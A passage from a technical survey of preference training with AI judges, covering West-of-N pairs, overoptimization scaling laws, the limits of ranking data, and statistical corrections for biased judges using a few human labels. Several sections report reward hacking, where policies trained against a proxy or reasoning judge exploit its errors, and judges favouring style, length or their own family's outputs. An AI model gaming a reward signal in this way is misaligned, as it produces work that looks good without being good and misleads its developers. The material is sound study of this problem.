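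*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) reports a milder version of this problem with real software tests. The tests sometimes passed faulty programs, but they were right on average, and training didn't increase the overall share of faulty programs that passed. Still, close to half of the undeserved reward went to programs with real bugs, mostly on tasks the researchers could have identified in advance.

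### Training on the best and worst answers

One way to limit a judge's mistakes is to use it only where the answers differ greatly. Pace, Mallinson and colleagues (2024), in *West-of-N*, do this to train a better reward model. They first fit a preference model to human comparisons. For each new prompt, the policy writes $N$ answers, usually 64, and the preference model picks the best and the worst. These two answers form a synthetic pair, and a new reward model trains on an equal mix of human and synthetic pairs. (The name combines "worst" and "best".)

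Their theorem assumes that the first model's estimate of the probability that one answer beats another is always within $\varepsilon$ of the truth. As $N$ grows, the label on the selected pair is then correct with probability at least $1 - 2\varepsilon$. This is because some pair of answers has a near-certain true preference, so the first model must give that pair a probability of at least $1-\varepsilon$. The pair it selects must have an estimate at least as high, and the true probability for that pair can be at most $\varepsilon$ below the estimate.

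The assumption is strong because it has to hold for every possible answer, and searching through many answers tends to find the ones a model misjudges most. The guarantee is also weak when the judge is inaccurate. With $\varepsilon = 0.3$, it is only 40%, worse than a coin toss.

Selection still worked well in the experiments. The researchers compared several reward models on summaries of Reddit posts. Each model started from the same half of the human data.

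| Training data | Agreement with held-out human choices | Win rate of the best of 64 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Human pairs only | 70.9% | 85.2% |
| Plus ordinary synthetic pairs ($N = 2$) | 70.2% | 85.0% |
| Plus best against random | 69.5% | 87.0% |
| Plus best against worst | 72.5% | 90.4% |

The win rates are measured against an ordinary answer from the supervised model, with a separate preference model as the evaluator. Labeling every pair of answers slightly hurt the reward model, since many pairs were too close for the first model to rank reliably. Using only the highest- and lowest-ranked answers helped at least as much as adding the other half of the human data.

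Much of this gain seems to come from the new reward model learning from the first model, which compared two answers side by side. Comparing answers this way is more accurate than scoring each one separately, and the first model agreed with the held-out human choices 72.5% of the time. The new model scores answers separately but reached the same figure. It also trained on answers from the policy it would later score, which may be why the win rate improved more than the agreement did.

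Correct labels aren't always useful either. The judge that scores A, B and C as 1, 2 and 0 would always pair B with C once all three had appeared. B is better than C, so the label is correct. But A never appears in a pair, so the data contain no evidence about whether the correct answer is better than the pleasing one.

### What best-of-N pairs teach

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, work out which reward function such pairs lead to. The cleanest case pairs the best of $N$ answers with a separate random answer from the same model. Let $F(y)$ be the chance that a random answer ranks no higher than $y$, and $F^-(y)$ the chance that it ranks strictly lower. Then the probability that $y$ is the best of $N$ is

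$$P_{\text{best}}(y) = F(y)^N - F^-(y)^N,$$

and a Bradley–Terry reward model with unlimited data learns

$$r(y) = \log\frac{P_{\text{best}}(y)}{P_{\text{base}}(y)} + \text{constant}.$$

This reward always ranks the answers in the judge's order, but the differences between their rewards depend on $N$ and on how common each answer was. With an accurate judge and $N = 4$, the learned reward puts A ahead of B by 1.30 and B ahead of C by 3.39, although both true differences are 1. With $N = 2$, the learned differences are 0.49 and 1.30.

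If a policy trains on these pairs with $\beta = 1$ and the original model as the reference, the formula implies that the exact solution multiplies $P_{\text{base}}$ by $P_{\text{best}}/P_{\text{base}}$, which leaves $P_{\text{best}}$. A single answer from the trained model therefore has the same distribution as the judge's pick from $N$ answers by the original model. If the judge ranks B first, the mean true reward is 0.90 before training, 1.07 with $N = 2$ or 3, 1.05 with $N = 4$ and just over 1.00 with $N = 8$. A larger $N$ makes the reward model more confident about the judge's ranking, including its errors.

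There is no such simple formula when the rejected answer comes from the same batch as the chosen one, as in West-of-N. The higher-ranked answer is always preferred, so an unrestricted reward model can always lower its loss by widening the gap between the two answers' scores. Pukdee and colleagues prove that for a bounded class of reward models, the result approaches the one for independent answers as $N$ grows.

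Even with an accurate judge, which their theory assumes, a larger $N$ has a drawback. The gap in learned reward between two answers grows roughly in proportion to $N$, which makes their order easier to learn from few pairs. But as $N$ grows, the pairs cover fewer of the possible comparisons. When $N$ is large enough, almost every pair compares the top answer with the bottom one, and the reward model gets little evidence about the answers in between. Pukdee and colleagues recommend a large $N$ when labels are scarce and a small one when they are cheap.

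In an experiment with answers by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 2,048 pairs with $N = 16$ trained a reward model as well as 8,192 pairs with $N = 2$, but required twice as many generated answers. On artificial data, the smaller $N$ eventually gave better results, by up to 10 percentage points, but this didn't happen with Llama's answers.

The learned reward also separates two answers more widely if the generator often produces answers that fall between them in quality. On a safety dataset, adding more low-scoring answers improved the reward model's accuracy, while adding more high-scoring ones reduced it substantially. A generator that rarely writes mediocre answers may therefore be a poor source of pairs for teaching the difference between harmful and acceptable answers.

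### The overoptimization curves

The rise and fall in the three-answer example has been familiar since *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured it systematically. Human labels were too expensive for so many measurements, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters served as the "gold" standard. It labeled 100,000 pairs, and the researchers used 90% of them to train smaller proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized against each proxy and tracked the gold score.

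Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. The gold score closely followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta\log d),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted constants, and this $\beta$ has nothing to do with the penalty. The first curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and then turns down. Gao and colleagues chose it using data up to $n = 1{,}000$ and then confirmed that it held up to $n = 60{,}000$. Larger proxies and more comparisons gave better gold scores, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons a proxy was barely better than chance. In their reinforcement learning runs, a KL penalty worked much like stopping early and didn't improve the gold score available at a given distance.

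Random error alone can't explain the downturn. Suppose the proxy equals the true reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed. The expected true reward of an answer then rises by

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{true reward})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{true reward}) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

for each extra point of proxy score. With equal variances, half of every apparent gain is real, and the true reward never falls. A decline needs errors that get worse among the highest-scoring answers. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) makes the related point that a proxy can be wrong about every score and do no harm, for instance if it adds the same constant to each one. A judge's average error is therefore a poor guide to how much training it can support.

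Overoptimization also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for overoptimization in reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4's verdicts in place of the gold score. Using a judge that reasons before it scores doesn't avoid the problem either. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, such judges do better on validation tests, but their advantage shrinks and often reverses once a policy is trained against them.

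Gao and colleagues couldn't find a clean rule for how the peak depends on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They treat the true rewards of possible answers as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. If a policy learns from $M$ comparisons and stays within a KL divergence of $K$, its gain in true reward is at most

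$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}},$$

where $p$ is the share of answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The first limit applies because a policy that stays close to its starting point can't select very strongly. The second applies because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers, and the best of that many normal draws is only about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log(2M)}$ above average.

The bound holds however the developer uses the comparisons, so generating more pairs and ranking them with a reward model fitted to the same $M$ comparisons can't raise it. Paying for more comparisons raises it, but slowly. If we ignore $p$, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the bound by only about 40%.

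Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of up to 4 billion parameters, and 600 to 300,000 comparisons. With noiseless labels, the square root of $\log M$ explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the best gold score. For the smallest proxy, plain $\log M$ fitted almost equally well, so the exact formula is less certain than the finding that the score grows slowly with $M$. The theory is also pessimistic in one way, since it assumes that a comparison gives no information about answers outside the pair, while real reward models generalize from one answer to similar ones.

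### Order without size

The limits so far come from a judge's mistakes or from too few comparisons. Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025) prove in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* that a limit remains even with a perfect judge and unlimited comparisons, because a comparison shows which of two answers is better but not by how much.

A small example, adapted from theirs, shows why this matters. A model can answer in a direct, formal or careful style, but it has to use the same style for three kinds of question because it can't tell them apart. The table gives each style's true reward in two possible worlds.

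| Question | Ranking | Direct, formal, careful in world 1 | Direct, formal, careful in world 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Direct, careful, formal | 1, 0, 0.9 | 1, 0, 0.1 |
| 2 | Direct, careful, formal | 1, 0, 0.9 | 1, 0, 0.1 |
| 3 | Formal, careful, direct | 0, 1, 0.9 | 0, 1, 0.1 |
| Total | | 2, 1, 2.7 | 2, 1, 0.3 |

The careful style is best in world 1 and the direct style is best in world 2. Every comparison comes out the same way in both worlds, so no training method that uses only comparisons can distinguish them. Standard RLHF in effect gives each style points for its rank on each question, so it would choose the direct style. That choice is wrong in world 1, where the careful style is never first but always nearly as good as the winner.

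The general theorem treats a pretrained model as a set $\mathcal{S}$ of ways to answer, which the paper calls circuits. Training can only change which circuit handles which query, and there are far more queries than the model can distinguish. For any such model and any training method, there is some objective on which the best achievable model outperforms the trained one by a factor of at least order $\sqrt{|\mathcal{S}|}$.

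The proof scales up the small example. With 100 circuits, it divides the queries into 10 equal groups that the model can't tell apart, each with a different circuit ranked first. The comparisons don't show which group matters most. Any trained model must use at least one of those 10 top-ranked circuits no more than 10% of the time. The proof then chooses true rewards that make the resulting loss as large as possible. The group with that rarely used circuit ranked first gets a reward of 1 from it and almost nothing from any other circuit. The other groups get about 0.01 from every circuit, with tiny differences that preserve their rankings. The trained model's average reward is then at most about 0.019, while always using that rarely used circuit would give 0.109, almost six times as much.

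This is a worst case, in which the rewards are chosen after the training method is fixed, so it doesn't show that ordinary preference training usually falls this far short. The shortfall can also be avoided if people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, in which they choose the better answer more often when it is better by a wider margin. How often they choose it then reveals the size of the difference, so noisy labels can carry information that perfectly consistent ones lack.

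Zhao and colleagues reply that nobody can verify that human inconsistency follows this rule. They also prove that a similar rule, in which the chance of winning is proportional to the reward, leads to an even larger worst-case loss, of order $|\mathcal{S}|$. Under that rule, we can infer from choices the ratio between two rewards for the same query, but not whether one query matters more than another.

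Synthetic labels are often closer to the theorem's assumptions than human labels, because many recipes remove the noise. For example, the LLM-jp-4 developers had numerical scores from their judge but trained only on the resulting pairs, and DPO treats a 2-point gap the same as a 9-point gap.

Zhao and colleagues also looked for the problem in practice. For each of 50 mathematics and reasoning questions, they found two correct answers, only one of which included a reconsideration of earlier steps. Gemini 2.0 Pro, standing in for a human annotator, preferred the answer without it in a substantial majority of cases. That preference is reasonable when both answers are correct, but training on it would discourage the model from checking its work. Like the careful style in world 1, checking may be what the model needs to get harder questions right.

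Adding a few numerical ratings to the rankings would help a lot. Zhao and colleagues cite a result from voting theory that a number of ratings proportional to $\log^2|\mathcal{S}|$ is enough to keep the loss within a constant factor. In the small example, rating the careful answer to any one of the three questions would distinguish the two worlds.

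## Correcting a biased AI judge with a few human labels

A few human labels can change the outcome of training against a biased AI judge, but only if developers use them to measure the judge's mistakes. Simply adding them to a large set of AI labels mostly wastes them.

### Why more labels don't remove a bias

Suppose a prompt has two answers with the same content, one in plain prose and the other full of headings and bullet points. People prefer the plain one 60% of the time, but an AI judge prefers it only 30% of the time. With 1,000 AI labels, the share that favors the plain answer will usually be within 3 points of 30%, and with 100,000, within 0.3 points. The extra labels reduce the noise but don't move the estimate toward 60%.

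With enough pairs like this one, DPO trains the student until the gap between its implicit rewards for the plain and formatted answers is $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the share of labels that favor the plain answer. Human labels alone would give a gap of +0.41, and the judge's labels alone give −0.85. If 10% of the labels are human, $p$ is 0.33 and the gap is −0.71, so the student still learns to prefer the formatted answer. More than two thirds of the labels would have to be human for the student to prefer the plain answer.

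Random errors do much less damage. A judge whose preferences matched people's, but which reversed 20% of its verdicts at random, would favor the plain answer 56% of the time, so the ranking would still be correct.

A tempting alternative is to estimate the bias from the judge's own comparisons and subtract it. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, show why this can't work without an extra assumption. They model the chance that answer $a$ beats answer $b$ as

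$$\sigma\big(\theta_a - \theta_b + c\,(x_a - x_b)\big),$$

where $\theta$ is quality, $x$ is 1 for an elaborately worded answer and 0 for a terse one, and $c$ is the judge's bias. Adding any amount to the quality of every elaborate answer and subtracting the same amount from $c$ leaves every probability unchanged. The comparisons therefore can't show whether elaborate answers win because they are better or because the judge likes elaboration. In 48 sets of real comparisons, every value of $c$ that the researchers tried fitted equally well, and collecting 26 times as many comparisons made no difference.

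Methods that remove a length bias without human labels assume that length is unrelated to quality. When Xu and colleagues applied such a correction to news summaries, where people tended to rate longer ones higher, the share of the best summaries identified fell from 52% to 43%.

Two kinds of extra information get around the problem. One comes from showing the judge the same content in a terse and an elaborate version, which reveals the bias directly if people have no preference between the versions. The other is a small set of trusted labels, which Xu and colleagues used to decide whether to switch the correction on. With at least 10 labels, their test never switched it on where it would have done harm, in 6,000 trials for each number of labels. But even with 40 labels, it switched the correction on in only 59% of the trials where length was misleading.

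### How biased current judges are

Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, compared five judges on pairs of answers with the same content. The style score in the table is the share of pairs where the judge chose the markdown version, minus the share where it chose plain prose. The length score is the share where it chose a padded answer, minus the share where it chose a shorter one. An unbiased judge would score zero on both. The last two columns give each judge's agreement with human choices on 400 comparisons of chatbot answers, first with a simple prompt and then with the best of four more elaborate methods.

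| Judge | Style bias | Length bias | Agreement, simple prompt | Agreement, best method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 0.40 | 66.0% | 66.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.72 | 0.24 | 63.5% | 71.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.68 | −0.12 | 58.0% | 69.5% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 0.40 | 0.44 | 65.0% | 69.5% |
| GPT-4o | 0.10 | −0.04 | 65.0% | 66.5% |

Some of the style score could reflect a real advantage, since formatting can make an answer easier to read. To check, Soumik asked two people to judge 30 of the pairs. They chose markdown 57% of the time on average, while four of the five AI judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time. The gap is large, though two people are too few to measure it precisely. Asking Gemini 2.5 Pro to reason step by step reduced its style bias only to 0.60.

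Position bias, a preference for whichever answer comes first, was at most 0.04 for every judge. This figure probably understates the problem, because the test used two identical answers and allowed ties, so a judge only had to notice that the texts matched. When Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, swapped the order of answers that differed in quality, between 8% and 53% of previously correct verdicts were reversed, depending on the judge.

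Their benchmark covers 12 biases and 18 judges. For most of the biases, the researchers took pairs of answers that humans had ranked and rewrote the worse answer to add an appealing but irrelevant feature, such as a confident tone or an impressive citation. They counted only verdicts that were correct before the change, to separate bias from other errors. Overall, the changes reversed 10% of correct verdicts for the most robust judge and 42% for the least. Accuracy on ordinary pairs predicted robustness poorly. Two reward models were both right about 83% of the time, but the changes reversed 11% of correct verdicts for one and 23% for the other.

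The judges in these two studies are mostly older models, and newer ones may do better. Xu and colleagues found no harmful preference for elaborate wording in GPT-5.1 or Claude Opus 4.8, though they tested Opus on only one set of 30 answers. In that test, they defined quality as the number of true statements minus the number of false ones, which is easier to judge than tact or usefulness.

A judge can also favor answers that resemble its own. *Preference Leakage* (2025) measured how much judges favored student models trained on data from related models. The average score was 2.8% when the judge and the model that generated the data came from different families, and 8.9% when they were different models from the same family. It was 19.3% when a Mistral model fine-tuned on the judge's output generated the data for a new Mistral student.

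This is a particular worry for recipes like LLM-jp-4's, where the judge had also written most of the student's fine-tuning data. The student wrote both answers in each pair, so the judge couldn't favor one author over another, but it could still favor the answer that sounded more like its own writing. Developers who then used the same model to evaluate the finished student wouldn't see this bias in the scores.

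### Subtracting the judge's mistakes

Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, use human labels to correct the training loss itself. They start with $N$ pairs that only the AI judge has labeled and a smaller set of $n$ pairs with human labels. They then ask the judge to label the human pairs too. Let $\ell(\pi;z)$ be the ordinary DPO loss on one pair with label $z$, where $z$ is the human label (1 if the first answer won, 0 if the second did) and $\hat z$ is the judge's. The debiased loss is

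$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DB}}(\pi) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{AI pairs}} \ell(\pi;\hat z) \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{human pairs}} w\,\big[\ell(\pi;\hat z) - \ell(\pi;z)\big].$$

The first term is the ordinary DPO loss on the AI labels. The second term subtracts an estimate of how much the judge's mistakes distort that loss. The weight $w$ is 1 when the same model wrote both sets of answers.

A little algebra shows what the correction does. Let $h$ be the implicit reward of the first answer minus that of the second. The bracket then equals $(z - \hat z)\,h$, which is zero whenever the judge and the person agree. When they disagree, the correction pushes the gap towards the person's choice. In the example with plain and formatted answers, the corrected loss is lowest where

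$$\sigma(h) = 0.30 + (0.60 - 0.30) = 0.60,$$

so the student learns the human preference even if nearly all the labels come from the judge.

Ordinary DPO pushes less on a pair as the gap between its implicit rewards grows in the right direction, but this correction keeps pushing equally hard. A policy flexible enough to treat one disputed pair separately could lower the loss indefinitely by widening that pair's gap. The theory rules this out by assuming that the implicit rewards are bounded, but nothing guarantees this when developers train a large network on a few hundred human labels.

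### When another model wrote the human-labeled answers

Human labels often come from an old dataset, whose answers another model wrote. The judge's mistakes on those answers may differ from its mistakes on the new ones. Xia and colleagues therefore weight each human pair by how much more likely the new generator was to produce it:

$$w = \frac{\pi_{\text{AI}}(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{Hum}}(y_1 \mid x)} \cdot \frac{\pi_{\text{AI}}(y_2 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{Hum}}(y_2 \mid x)},$$

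where $\pi_{\text{AI}}$ wrote the answers in the AI-labeled pairs and $\pi_{\text{Hum}}$ wrote those in the human-labeled pairs. If the old probabilities are unavailable, developers have to estimate the weights, for instance by training a classifier to tell the two sets of pairs apart.

Both sets must have the same distribution of prompts, because the weights adjust only for differences between answers. Human labels on chat questions would not correct a judge's mistakes on medical ones. The old generator must also have produced every kind of answer that the new one produces. Otherwise, there are no human labels to show how accurately the judge scores the missing kinds, and weighting cannot make up for that.

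Even with overlap, large weights can make the correction unreliable. Suppose the new generator formats 80% of its answers and the old one formatted 20%. A human pair with two formatted answers then has a weight of 16, although only 4% of the human pairs are like this. By a standard approximation, 1,000 human pairs weighted this way give about as precise an estimate as 95 unweighted pairs. Weights can also grow quickly with answer length. If the new generator gives each word of two 100-word answers 5% more probability than the old one did, the weight is more than 17,000, and a few pairs could determine the whole correction. The theory requires an average of $w^\delta$ to be finite for some $\delta > 2$. This limits how often such weights occur, but the correction can still be very noisy on a small dataset.

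Under these assumptions and Bradley–Terry, the main theorem bounds how far the trained policy's mean true reward is from that of the ideal policy for the same $\beta$. The difference is at most of order

$$\frac{1}{\beta\epsilon}\left[\left(\frac{v}{N}\right)^{1/4} + \left(\frac{v\,\nu}{n}\right)^{1/4} + \sqrt{\nu}\,\|\hat w - w\|\right],$$

where $v$ measures the complexity of the policies, $\nu$ is the rate at which judge and humans disagree, and $\|\hat w - w\|$ is the error in the estimated weights. With correct weights, more data of both kinds drives the difference to zero, even if the judge never becomes less biased. In the second term, halving the disagreement rate is worth as much as doubling the number of human labels. The fourth roots mean that it takes 16 times as much data to halve the first two terms, or 4 times as much under stricter conditions.

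The bound is useless as a forecast because it depends on $\epsilon$, the minimum probability that the reference model must give to every possible answer, and a real model gives most long answers a probability near zero. The theorem shows which quantities matter but not how well the method will do with 1,000 labels.

### A version without Bradley–Terry

Bradley–Terry causes trouble when people nearly always agree on the better answer. A preference close to 100% implies an almost infinite gap in reward, and the penalty for leaving the reference model then has little effect. Xia and colleagues offer a second method, debiased identity preference optimization (DIPO), which instead maximizes

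$$P(\pi \succ \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),$$

where $P(\pi \succ \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ is the probability that a person prefers the student's answer to the reference model's. At every step, both models answer new prompts and the judge compares the answers. The method then subtracts the judge's bias, estimated from the human pairs after reweighting them to resemble that comparison. As the student moves away from the answers that people labeled, the weights become more extreme.

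A version of the correction that uses the judge's exact probabilities estimates a fixed student's win rate with the lowest variance that theory allows, but only if the judge's probabilities converge to people's and AI comparisons vastly outnumber human ones. This guarantee doesn't extend to training, for which Xia and colleagues prove a looser bound that includes the gap between the policy the optimizer finds and the best one.

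Their experiments also depart from the theory by clipping every DIPO weight to between 0.8 and 1.25. Clipping stops a few pairs from dominating, but a pair that should have a weight of 16 gets a weight of 1.25, so some of the bias remains. Widening the range to between 0.7 and 1.43 made the results slightly worse.

### Results on text and images

The experiments covered completing film reviews positively, summarizing Reddit posts, and answering in a dialogue. Xia and colleagues deliberately biased the judges towards the first answer, longer summaries, or answers to which the judge itself assigned a high probability. The judges matched the target labels on only 63% to 67% of pairs. The target labels came from models rather than people: a sentiment model for the film reviews and Claude Haiku 5.5 for the other two tasks, usually for 20% of the pairs.

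The table gives win rates in percent against the untrained student's completions for film reviews and against answers from the original datasets for the other tasks. The model that supplied the target labels also scored these comparisons. IPO is the second method without the correction.

| Training | Film reviews | Summaries | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, mixed labels | 83.1 | 71.8 | 57.0 |
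| Debiased DPO | 86.8 | 74.6 | 59.7 |
| DPO, all target labels | 89.9 | 81.6 | 64.5 |
| IPO, mixed labels | 70.2 | 65.6 | 58.8 |
| DIPO | 73.5 | 69.8 | 60.6 |
| DIPO+ | 86.8 | 75.8 | 62.7 |
| IPO, all target labels | 89.5 | 78.3 | 63.6 |

Debiased DPO closed between 29% and 55% of the gap between training on mixed labels and training on all target labels. A second judge from OpenAI that wasn't used in training also preferred it to ordinary DPO, by about 2 points each on summaries and dialogue. DIPO was less consistent, and the second judge rated its summaries slightly below those of uncorrected IPO. The margins of error were about 1 point for summaries and 2 for dialogue, and don't cover variation between training runs. Estimating the weights improved debiased DPO's summaries by only 0.6 points over setting every weight to 1.

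DIPO+ adds a win-rate estimate based only on the target labels, and it did much better than DIPO. But adding that estimate at full strength, the default setting, also halves the effective KL penalty, so some of the gain may come from letting the student move further from the reference model.

*Debiased DPO for Diffusion Models* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) applies nearly the same correction to image generators and shows that it is equivalent to changing the labels on the human-labeled pairs. If people label a quarter of the pairs, each correction counts four times. When the judge labels a pair 0 and a person labels it 1, the training target becomes 4, and in the reverse case it becomes −3. On average, these targets cancel the judge's bias, even though they aren't valid probabilities.

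With 25% of the human labels, the method performed almost as well as training on all of them, and it beat standard DPO with the same number of human labels. It helped most when the synthetic labels differed most from human preferences. The guarantee assumes that people label a random sample of the pairs and that the synthetic labeler was not trained on those labels. A reward model fitted to the human labels would tend to reproduce them, so the measured disagreement and the correction would both shrink towards zero. Many pipelines fit their reward models this way and would need to hold back some human labels for the correction.

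### How much a human label is worth

A correction's value is easiest to calculate in evaluation. Suppose a developer wants to know how often people prefer a new model's answers to an old one's, and the true rate is about 50%. With 500 human labels alone, the estimate's standard error is 2.2 percentage points.

With unlimited AI labels, the simple correction takes the judge's average over all the pairs and subtracts its average error on the 500 human-labeled pairs. If the judge and the humans disagree on a share $e$ of pairs, with errors equally common in both directions, the variance is $e/n$, compared with $0.25/n$ for human labels alone. At 10% disagreement, the 500 human labels therefore give the same precision as 1,250 would alone ($0.25/0.10 = 2.5$ times as many). At 25% disagreement, the variance is the same as with human labels alone.

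A tuned correction takes a weighted average of the corrected estimate and the plain human average, with the weight chosen to minimize the variance. It multiplies the value of each label by

$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2} = \frac{1}{4e(1-e)},$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the judge's labels and the human ones. The expression on the right applies to this symmetric case.

| Disagreement | 500 labels with the simple correction | 500 labels with the tuned correction |
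|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2,500 | 2,632 |
| 10% | 1,250 | 1,389 |
| 25% | 500 | 667 |
| 37% | 338 | 536 |

At 25% disagreement, the tuned correction still gains a third. The last row matches the summary judge in Xia and colleagues' experiments. With a judge that poor, the simple correction is worse than ignoring the judge. In every row, the gain depends on the judge's quality, and adding more AI labels cannot increase the gain.

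Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that no unbiased method can beat the tuned correction when the judge and the humans mark each answer only as right or wrong and the human labels come from a random sample. They also prove that if the judge agrees with the true scores at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated model succeeds, then $\rho^2 \le 0.5$, which means the judge can help at most as much as doubling the number of human labels.

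High agreement with human labels is easy to reach when the evaluated model is good. If a model answers 90% of questions correctly, a judge that approves everything is right 90% of the time but provides no information. A judge with the same 90% agreement that catches every wrong answer, but also rejects one in nine correct ones, makes each human label 1.8 times as valuable. If the judge instead makes equal numbers of wrong approvals and wrong rejections, each label is only 1.25 times as valuable.

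The win-rate example is consistent with this limit, because a judge that agrees with people 90% of the time is well above the evaluated model's score of 50%. But this exception matters only when the judge is good. In the symmetric case, the multiplier exceeds two only when agreement is above about 85%, and Lee and colleagues' large labeler, at 78%, would give about 1.5. When Dorner and colleagues used GPT-4 to judge chatbot answers, the best possible multiplier stayed below two for all six models. On multiple-choice questions judged right or wrong, it exceeded two only when the leading models of the time judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B.

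### Whether the limit applies to training

The proof of the factor of two doesn't cover training. It applies to unbiased estimates of a single average, whereas a student learns from many different pairs and can benefit from somewhat biased labels. The proof's condition also fits training poorly, because developers can put the two answers in random order. The average label is then 50% however good the student is, so there is no high success rate for the judge to fall below. In Xia and colleagues' theorem, the value of a human label grows as disagreement falls and isn't capped at two.

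Part of the reasoning carries over to training. For any given policy, the DPO loss is an average over pairs, and the debiased loss estimates it with the simple correction at full strength. If the judge is poor, that estimate can be noisier than one from the human labels alone. One remedy is to tune the correction by averaging the debiased loss with the loss on the human pairs. The result is still unbiased if the weights are correct. DIPO+ similarly gives the corrected and target-only estimates equal weight by default.

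Xia and colleagues compare their methods with training on mixed labels and training on all the target labels, but not with training on only the 20% of target labels their methods use. Their results therefore show that correcting a biased judge is better than trusting it. When a judge disagreed with the target labels on at least a third of pairs, ignoring the AI labels might have worked as well as correcting them.

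## Pairs sampled afresh from the model in training

In on-policy DPO, the model being trained generates new pairs of answers in every round, and an outside judge ranks the answers in each pair. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) reports that this consistently beats offline DPO on a fixed set of pairs but requires far more resources, because every round needs new answers and labels. The main theoretical explanation for the advantage is coverage.

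### How rarely a good answer comes up

Let $\pi$ be the policy that writes the answers, and let $\pi^*$ be the ideal policy, meaning the exact solution for the true reward at the chosen $\beta$. A standard measure of coverage is

$$C = \max_{x,y}\ \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi(y \mid x)}.$$

A value of 1 means that the two policies agree. A large value means that $\pi$ hardly ever writes some answer that the ideal policy gives often. (Sharpening also depends on coverage, but of the model's favorite answer rather than a good one.)

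Suppose a good answer has a probability of 0.001 under the starting model, and its true reward is 3 points higher than that of every other answer. With $\beta = 0.5$, the ideal policy gives this answer with probability 0.29, so $C$ is about 288. Only one pair in 500 from the starting model contains it. A developer who samples four answers per prompt, as in the LLM-jp-4 recipe, has a 0.4% chance of seeing it, and would need to sample about 3,000 answers to have a 95% chance.

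*The Coverage Principle* (2025) argues that a pretrained model's coverage, meaning its probability of giving high-quality answers, determines whether post-training and best-of-N sampling can succeed. It also shows that next-word prediction tends to produce good coverage as a by-product, even though the usual pretraining loss can be a poor predictor of later performance.

An earlier paper, *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024), proved that offline DPO needs the starting model to cover every policy that training could produce, while RLHF with fresh samples needs it to cover only the policies close to the starting model. This is because the DPO loss depends only on answers in the data. Take the three answers from earlier, A (correct), B (wrong but pleasing) and C (poor), and suppose the data contain only comparisons of B with C. With $\beta = 1$, the loss is lowest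 whenever B is 4.5 times as likely as C, whatever the probability of A. The mean true reward could then be anywhere from 0.82 to almost 2. RLHF measures the KL penalty on new samples from the policy, so the penalty rises if the policy drifts towards answers that the reference model rarely gives.

This also helps explain why DPO often makes both the chosen and the rejected answers less likely. If the network generalizes well, the lost probability goes to better answers that the data never contained. Otherwise, it can go to worse ones. Song, Swamy and colleagues proposed a compromise that trains on the old pairs with DPO and uses fresh, unlabeled answers only to measure the penalty. It beat plain DPO on summaries and general chat.

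### Why the second batch teaches more

Coverage was a fixed property of the starting model in the 2024 analysis. In *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) track how it changes during training.

In the earlier example, the starting model gives the good answer with probability 0.001. If a sound judge labels 50,000 pairs from that model for prompts like this one, about 100 of them compare the good answer with another. Those 100 pairs are enough to estimate the good answer's 3-point lead with a standard error of about 0.47. Even if the estimate is one standard error too low, the updated student gives the good answer with probability 0.14. The next 50,000 pairs, sampled from the updated student, then contain nearly 12,000 such comparisons, which cut the standard error to about 0.04. Getting the same precision from the starting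 model alone would take almost 6 million pairs.

The theorem covers policies of the form

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(\theta^\top \phi(x,y)\big),$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting model, $\phi$ is a list of $d$ fixed features of an answer, and training chooses only the weights $\theta$. The ideal policy has weights $\theta^*$, and the error is the distance between $\theta$ and $\theta^*$. Let $C(r)$ be the worst coverage of the ideal policy by any policy within distance $r$ of it. (The paper measures coverage here by how much the features vary under each policy, which can give a much smaller number than the ratio above.) If the current error is at most $r_k$ and the judge labels $n$ new pairs, then after the next update, with high probability,

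$$r_{k+1}^2 \lesssim \frac{C(r_k)}{n},$$

apart from factors for the number of features, the size of the rewards and logarithms. Once $n$ is large enough for the first update to reduce the error, the new policy covers the ideal one better. The same number of pairs then reduces the error further in the next round, and so on until ordinary sampling noise takes over.

An offline learner always has the coverage of the starting model. Let $R$ be the radius of the region that training searches. In the worst case, any offline method needs at least on the order of

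$$n_{\text{offline}} \gtrsim \frac{C(R)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

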